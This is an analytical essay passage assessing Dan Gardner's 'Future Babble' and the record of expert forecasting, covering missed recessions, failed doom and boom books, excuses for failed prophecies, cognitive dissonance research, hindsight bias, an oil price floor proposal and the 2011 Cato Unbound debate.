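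Forecasters are sometimes right to extend a trend. In Tetlock's study, a simple rule that did so was about as accurate as the best group of experts. Anyone who had extended China's growth in 1990 would have foreseen the next few decades far better than Attali, who expected China to stop mattering. The forecasts about Japan failed because people extended a trend for a generation and gave little thought to what might end it.

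### The recessions economists missed

Economists' forecasts are easier to check, since they usually give a number and a year. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the IMF, wrote in 2001 that their "record of failure to predict recessions is virtually unblemished". In a later paper, *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, Ahir and Loungani counted 88 recessions worldwide between 2008 and 2012, defined as years when a country's output fell. They then checked the average professional forecast for each country by September of the year before. Forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009. For 2010 they predicted eight, three of which happened. Official bodies such as the IMF did no better.

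Part of this failure comes from the kind of forecast that clients ask for. An economist who sees a 30 per cent chance of recession, but has to give a single figure for next year's growth, will sensibly predict growth. Such a forecaster can miss every recession and still understand the risks quite well. But Ahir and Loungani also found that forecasters were slow to react once a recession had begun, which this defence doesn't cover. In late August 1990, a month into an American recession, Alan Greenspan, the head of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that those who thought it had started were "reasonably certain to be wrong".

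Gardner's best-known example is a *BusinessWeek* survey of 54 economists' forecasts for 2008, published in December 2007, the month the American recession officially began. All 54 said there would be no recession. The economists were reading the same data and one another's forecasts, so the survey is better evidence of how closely they follow each other than of how often they are wrong. If each had independently had even a one in ten chance of predicting a recession, the odds of all 54 missing it would have been about 1 in 300.

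The *Economist*'s 1984 contest, in which the London dustmen tied for first place, has a similar weakness as well as a tiny sample. All sixteen participants forecast the same ten years, and they had to predict the price of oil, among other things. A single surprise, such as the oil price collapse soon afterwards, could have determined much of the ranking.

Gardner also reports that the financial writer Charles Morris checked about ten years of forecasts from the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In the late 1990s the council predicted modest growth, but the economy grew much faster. In 2000 it raised its forecasts sharply, just before a slump. The council's economists tended to expect recent trends to continue.

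### Doom and boom on the bestseller list

Forecasters in banks and governments rarely predict disaster, but authors of popular books often do. In 1987 Ravi Batra, an economist who believed that depressions come in long cycles, published *The Great Depression of 1990*. The hardback reached the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list and spent ten months on the list, and the paperback spent nineteen. A recession began in 1990, and for a while Batra looked like a better forecaster than Greenspan. But the recession was short and mild, and the American economy then boomed, though Batra kept writing books through the decade that predicted a depression.

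His optimistic counterparts, James Glassman and Kevin Hassett, published *Dow 36,000* in 1999. They argued that shares are hardly riskier than bonds over long periods, so investors had been paying far too little for them. They said the Dow Jones index of American shares should rise to about three and a half times its level within a few years. The index peaked below 12,000 soon afterwards and began a long fall.

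The Dow passed 36,000 in November 2021, but that does not make the forecast a late success, because timing was the main part of the claim, as it was in Ehrlich's forecasts of famine. Reaching 36,000 in four years would have required gains of about 37 per cent a year, while reaching it in 22 years took about 6 per cent a year, an ordinary return on shares.

### The recession that did not come

The record up to 2012 suggests that economists are too reluctant to predict recessions. But many of them predicted a US recession for 2023 that did not happen. Steve Hanke of Johns Hopkins University predicted "one whopper of a recession". He reasoned that the money supply had jumped during the pandemic and was now shrinking, and that spending would fall too once people had used up the extra cash.

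A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn't happen?*, quotes Hanke's reply about what went wrong. He said he had changed his forecast but not his model, because the lag between changes in the money supply and their effect on the economy is "long and variable". He now expected a recession in late 2024, but none came then either. Hanke had correctly predicted the rise in inflation to about 9 per cent. But if the lag can be any length, a recession's failure to arrive by a given date can't count against his theory.

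Ahir and Loungani suggest that one reason economists miss recessions is that they have more to lose from wrongly predicting a recession than to gain from correctly predicting one. The false alarm about 2023 is hard to explain this way, unless what forecasters fear is being wrong alone. Predicting growth was safe in 2007 because everyone else was doing it, but by 2022 many forecasters were predicting recession, so those who did were not alone.

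The economic historian Tyler Goodspeed, chief economist at ExxonMobil, thinks nobody could have done much better. He studied 132 recessions in Britain and America since 1700 for a book published in 2026. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Are we headed toward recession?*, that long expansions are no more likely to end than short ones, and that bigger booms do not lead to deeper slumps. He thinks recessions come from effectively random shocks, such as wars, pandemics and bank frauds, and that people invent patterns because they dislike randomness. Gardner says much the same about forecasts in general.

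Goodspeed's evidence rules out some popular warning signs, but it can't show that none exist. Ahir and Loungani found that forecasters started lowering their forecasts earlier when a recession involved a banking crisis, so some recessions do seem to have warning signs. Even if recessions start at random, that doesn't excuse economists for failing to notice one that has already started. Goodspeed himself puts the chance of an energy-related recession in the United States at about one in ten in any given year. The oil shock of 2026 had not caused one by the autumn, and in October the EIA assumed that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent over the year, the same as in 2025.

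## What lessons does Gardner draw, and how well do they hold up?

Ehrlich, Rubin and Hanke all explained why their theories had survived failed forecasts. Gardner thinks this is normal, and in *Future Babble* he lists the excuses forecasters make.

Some forecasters excuse a failed prediction by saying it was almost right. Someone who expected the Soviet Union to last could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly saved it. Others say that an event nobody could have foreseen spoiled a sound prediction. Some call their prophecy self-negating, saying that people heeded it and prevented the disaster. Others tell critics to wait and see, as Ehrlich did about famine, or say they only claimed that something could happen. Attali could use this last excuse, since Gardner quotes him calling a catastrophic war "possible, even probable".

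A forecast can be worded to give the forecaster an excuse if it fails. In 1982 the writer Jonathan Schell said that a nuclear holocaust "will occur" unless countries gave up their nuclear weapons, "if not today, then tomorrow". Because he gave no final date, the forecast can never be proved wrong. During the Asian currency crisis of the late 1990s, the economist Paul Krugman warned that the region could face a slump like that of the 1930s unless governments brought in currency controls. Most did not, and Asia was booming again within two years. The word "could" gives Krugman an excuse, but his warning is easier to check than Schell's because the danger he described was immediate.

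Gardner accepts some excuses for failed predictions. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases and later phased them out, and the layer has begun to recover. Gardner does not give the same credit to the warnings about Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong.

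We can test the claim that a prediction failed because people heeded it by looking at places where they didn't. Italy and Russia did far less about Y2K than the United States and also had few failures, which suggests that much of the American spending was unnecessary, although some of the countries that prepared less also relied less on old computer systems. The fault itself was real, and programmers found it in a great many programs. Countries can't be compared this way on ozone because they share one atmosphere, but scientists measured the chlorine in it rising before the controls took hold and falling afterwards.

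### Camping and Kondratieff

Harold Camping, an 89-year-old American evangelist, announced that Jesus would return on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Gardner wrote in his column *Apocalypse Now! Or Soon. Ish* that he would bet a week's pay that Camping would not admit a mistake if the prediction failed. The column concluded that true believers are never wrong. Camping had already been wrong about 6 September 1994, and after 21 May passed, he moved his prediction of the end of the world to 21 October. But in March 2012 he told his listeners that he had been wrong, that setting a date was sinful and that he had no new one.

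In *Not Only Crazy People Believe Crazy Things*, Gardner compares Camping with investors who believe in the Kondratieff cycle. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff studied old records of prices and production, and thought he saw capitalist economies rise and fall in waves of about 50 years. His data covered only two and a half waves, so the pattern could easily have been coincidence, but he expected a depression in the 1930s and it came. In 1972 the banker David Rosenau and the journalist James Shuman used the cycle to predict that the 1970s would bring prosperity, full employment and no inflation. They wrote that if they were wrong, the wave was "only a statistical illusion". Inflation and unemployment were high that decade, but the theory became more popular than ever.

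Joseph Granville, an investment adviser, predicted in 1976 that a depression would begin in 1983, but a long boom began that year. In 1985 Granville explained that the cycle behind his forecast could last from 48 to 60 years. Counting from the crash of 1929, the next depression would then begin between 1977 and 1989. Some kind of slump was almost bound to happen in a period that long, and the stock market did crash in 1987. But no depression followed, so even the looser forecast failed.

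Granville fits Gardner's lesson well, but the rest of the story fits less well because most of the people Gardner names as believers after 1972 had not made the forecast that failed. Gardner doesn't say what Rosenau and Shuman did when their own test went against them.

Another of his examples is misdated. General John DeWitt, who was in charge of security on the US Pacific coast after Pearl Harbor, wanted to remove Japanese Americans because he expected sabotage. Gardner says that after two years without any, DeWitt called its absence a "disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come. DeWitt actually wrote this in February 1942, ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, when he recommended the removal. His reasoning was still bad, because sabotage and its absence can't both be evidence of a plot, but he was not explaining away two years of contrary evidence.

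### Does cognitive dissonance explain the excuses?

Gardner's explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, which people may relieve by explaining the evidence away. He illustrates it with *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a small sect near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, said that flying saucers would rescue the believers before a flood on 21 December 1954. When nothing happened, she said God had spared the world because of the group's faith. By Gardner's account, the members who had given up jobs and possessions became more convinced.

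*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, by the independent scholar Thomas Kelly (2025), compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. Martin's chief follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had published her warnings in a magazine in September and October. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing". Festinger's team nevertheless wrote that the group did little to win converts until the prophecy failed.

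The researchers also helped produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers thought Riecken had a special spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the world being spared only after he came back and said his doubts were gone.

The group soon broke up, and 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings neither describe nor defend the prophecy. Kelly cites studies of Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed prophecies did not strengthen belief or recruitment, and often weakened them. He also thinks scholars overestimate how many sects survive such failures, because a surviving sect is easier to find than one that has dissolved. Gardner's evidence may have the same bias. A forecaster who drops a theory usually stops writing books about it, so a search through old books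 will turn up mainly forecasters who kept their theories.

Kelly goes too far when he says that every major claim in *When Prophecy Fails* is false. He accepts that members kept up the belief for a few days. His evidence that Martin recanted includes a 1955 magazine report in which she said she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". In the same report, Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted. Both remarks reinterpret the prophecy rather than admit a mistake, so they support Gardner's view that people seldom say they were wrong. But Kelly's evidence undermines the stronger claim, which Gardner quotes from Festinger, that believers often emerge more convinced than ever.

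Gardner also wrote that decades of research supported Festinger's theory. Much of that research used an experiment in which students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. According to the theory, students who feel they chose to write it should feel more dissonance than those who followed instructions, and so should move further towards the essay's position.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. In most of the laboratories, the essay argued for higher tuition fees. Average support for the policy afterwards was 2.60 among students reminded that they could refuse and 2.66 among those not reminded, so choice made no difference. Both groups supported it more than students who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14.

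Arguing against one's own view therefore seems to shift it a little, and it also made the students uncomfortable. But among those free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that discomfort drives the change. Perhaps they disliked the policy more to begin with. The students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, in which case dissonance isn't needed to explain the shift.

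In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) say this did not disprove the theory, because they tested only one of its standard experiments. The study they based theirs on had only ten people in each group. Critics objected that students in the low-choice group still felt fairly free, and the team replied that some earlier studies had reported success with even higher levels of perceived choice. The team also warned that new explanations for every failed test could make the theory impossible to refute.

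None of these students had made a forecast, so the experiment offers little direct evidence about forecasters. Tetlock's experts had made forecasts, and they did make excuses, whatever the cause. Public forecasters also have a simpler motive. In their last contribution to a 2011 debate at Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock argue that a famous pundit has little to gain from a fair test of accuracy and does best to avoid being held to a specific claim. An author who sells books about a theory has a similar reason not to say that it failed, whether or not the failure causes any inner discomfort.

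### Does the past look safer than it was?

In 2010 the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that America had enjoyed 70 fat years and was entering "the lean years". Gardner, in *Doomed to be wrong*, answered that eminent people are always announcing a grim new era. In the early 1990s *Bankruptcy 1995* spent months on the bestseller list and helped spread the belief that American debt was about to pass the point of no return, but by the end of the decade the government had record surpluses. In 1973 the economist Robert Heilbroner expected pollution, scarce resources and economic collapse to cause the greatest crisis in history, and thought only a savagely totalitarian government might hold civilisation together. A year later the historian Geoffrey Barraclough reviewed nine gloomy books, some predicting a depression and others fascism, and thought the most likely outcome was both.

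Gardner says people forget such fears partly because of hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to remember having expected it more than they did. He imagines asking someone in 1989 how likely a depression was in 1990, then asking the same person 21 years later to recall the answer. Knowing that no depression came, the person would remember having worried less than they really had. Old troubles therefore seem mild, and today's seem unusually frightening.

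Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, most overestimated the probabilities they had given to outcomes that then happened. The effect is usually modest in such experiments, so Gardner exaggerates when he calls it almost certain in any one case.

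*Bankruptcy 1995* was wrong about 1995, but it is a weaker example than Gardner suggests, because fears like those in the book helped to prevent what it predicted. He writes that the savage cuts it demanded never came, but Congress raised taxes and limited spending in 1993, partly because of worry about the deficit. The boom of the late 1990s then removed much of the remaining deficit.

Friedman's forecast is hard to score because "lean years" has no clear meaning. The American economy grew slowly from mid-2009 to early 2020, but this was its longest expansion on record. Gardner's remark that a flipped coin would do as well as Friedman doesn't help, because a forecast can only be compared with a coin flip if it is precise enough to be judged right or wrong.

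Hindsight bias is also a reason to take old fears more seriously. The nuclear war Schell feared did not come, but if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 40 years would still have been about 67 per cent. The absence of war is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find appalling, though hindsight makes it easy to assume there was hardly any.

### A plan that needs no price forecast

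Gardner thinks governments should choose policies that work whether or not a forecast comes true. In *With Oil, It's Deja Vu All Over Again*, Gardner (2011) proposed a floor on the price of oil. He argued that when oil is expensive, everyone wants to use less of it, but when the price falls, drivers stop caring about efficiency and companies and governments abandon their research. The floor would be a tax that applies only when the market price drops below a set level and grows as the price falls further. The government would use the revenue to cut other taxes.

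Suppose the floor is $80 a barrel and the tax makes up the whole difference:

| Market price | Tax | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $0 | $120 |
| $70 | $10 | $80 |
| $40 | $40 | $80 |

A company that can make an oil substitute for $75 a barrel would normally have to guess whether oil will stay above $75 for as long as its factory runs. With the price floor, it can always undercut oil, so it can build the factory without forecasting the price of oil.

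Brent crude stayed above $80 a barrel until late 2014 and fell below $30 in January 2016. An $80 floor would have cost buyers nothing for more than three years, and then imposed a tax of over $50 a barrel just as interest in saving oil was fading.

The plan still needs some forecasts. Someone has to set the floor, and $80 would be a bad bargain if oil stayed at $30 for decades and substitutes never became cheap. The company also has to guess whether a later government will abolish the tax once it starts to hurt. And the floor makes sense only to people who agree with Gardner that climate change and the cost of depending on the Middle East make using less oil worth paying for.

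Gardner and Tetlock apply the same thinking to other risks in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), their lead essay for the Cato Unbound debate. An earthquake killed 181 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011, while a somewhat larger one had killed hundreds of thousands in Haiti a year earlier. They credit New Zealand's building standards, which protect people no matter when an earthquake comes. But they admit that a country could spend without limit on preparing. Tokyo builds skyscrapers to the highest standard because a major earthquake there is almost certain. Whether another city should do the same depends on how likely an earthquake is there, so planners still need to estimate that probability even if they don't need to know the date.

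### False alarms and precaution

Gardner begins his first column on Camping by saying that predictions of the world's end are best ignored, given their track record. That record is weak evidence. If a prediction had come true, nobody would be left to count it, so the record would contain only failures however dangerous the world was. A better reason to ignore Camping was that he calculated the date from the Bible.

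For smaller disasters, past false alarms are a reason to think a new warning is less likely to be true, but they don't prove it false. Gardner accepts this when he says that Friedman may be right. If nine in ten warnings of some kind are false, the next one still has a one in ten chance of being true. Whether to act on it depends on how much harm the disaster would do and how burdensome the precaution would be.

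Gardner and Tetlock use the example of asteroids, estimating that tracking most of them would cost a few hundred million dollars and a string of defences in orbit would cost a few trillion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a strike that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion. A $300 million tracking system that halves this loss saves $500 million on average, so it is worth buying even though it will probably never be needed. The orbital defences are not worth buying because they would cost far more than the entire expected loss.

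The finance professor John Cochrane wrote in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that people should insure against events according to how painful they would be as much as how probable they are. If a family insures its house for 40 years and never has a fire, that doesn't mean it made 40 false predictions.

This defense applies to many people who warn of unlikely disasters, but not to Ehrlich. He called famine certain, and cutting off India's food aid would have been a terrible precaution to base on a forecast that might be wrong.

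### The hedgehogs reply

Cochrane also defended hedgehogs as forecasters. He agreed that economists are bad at saying what will happen next, but thought this was often a sign that markets work. If people knew that shares would rise tomorrow, they would buy them today and the price would rise at once. He said economists are better at forecasting what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy, and that a few firm principles help with these conditional forecasts. His example was Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not reduce unemployment and would lead to stagflation, as happened in the 1970s.

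One success can't show that hedgehogs are good at this. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) that researchers can score conditional forecasts by waiting to see which conditions come true. The condition in Krugman's warning about Asia did come true, since most governments rejected the controls, but the slump he feared did not follow. Gardner and Tetlock replied that the idea deserves a test but a fair one would be hard to run. Governments rarely do exactly what a forecaster had in mind, which gives the forecaster another excuse.

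In his essay for Cato Unbound, Hanson asks why so few people seem to want accuracy. He had tried to sell companies prediction markets, in which employees bet on things like sales and completion dates. Managers usually believed the markets were cheap and accurate but turned them down anyway. Hanson thinks people follow pundits largely to associate themselves with someone impressive or with a point of view. Gardner's explanation, that people want relief from uncertainty, does not account for the managers' refusal so easily, since a more accurate forecast should give them that relief too.

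Hanson wants to legalise bets and make it shameful to refuse them. The bet between Simon and Ehrlich suggests this would not be enough, because Ehrlich kept many of his admirers after losing. Hanson partly anticipates the problem by saying track records work only if people respect them.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed combining the two styles of thinking. In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), he described asking experts only for facts, such as who wants to influence a decision, what they want and how much power they have. He then used a model based on game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to one another's choices, to make the prediction. He wrote that the CIA and others credited such methods with about 90 per cent accuracy. In May 2010 he used game theory to predict that Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, faced replacement within a year,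 especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell in February 2011, but a Brotherhood president did not take office until 2012.

Hanson doubted that the model had ever been tested against a wide range of foxes. Bueno de Mesquita answered that it had won a 2003 government contest on al-Qaeda's tactics and targets, but that contest compared only about six quantitative methods. Gardner and Tetlock wanted to know whether the model could beat the simple average of forecasts from the experts who supplied its facts. Such an average often beats 80 per cent or more of the individual experts, so a model that does the same may have added nothing. In Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita agreed to a test.

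According to Freethink's *Dan Gardner*, Gardner now writes PastPresentFuture, a newsletter on history, psychology, risk and decision-making. His 2023 book with the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, *How Big Things Get Done*, relies much less on collected stories than *Future Babble* did. It draws on Flyvbjerg's records of more than 16,000 large projects, only 8.5 per cent of which met both their budget and their schedule.
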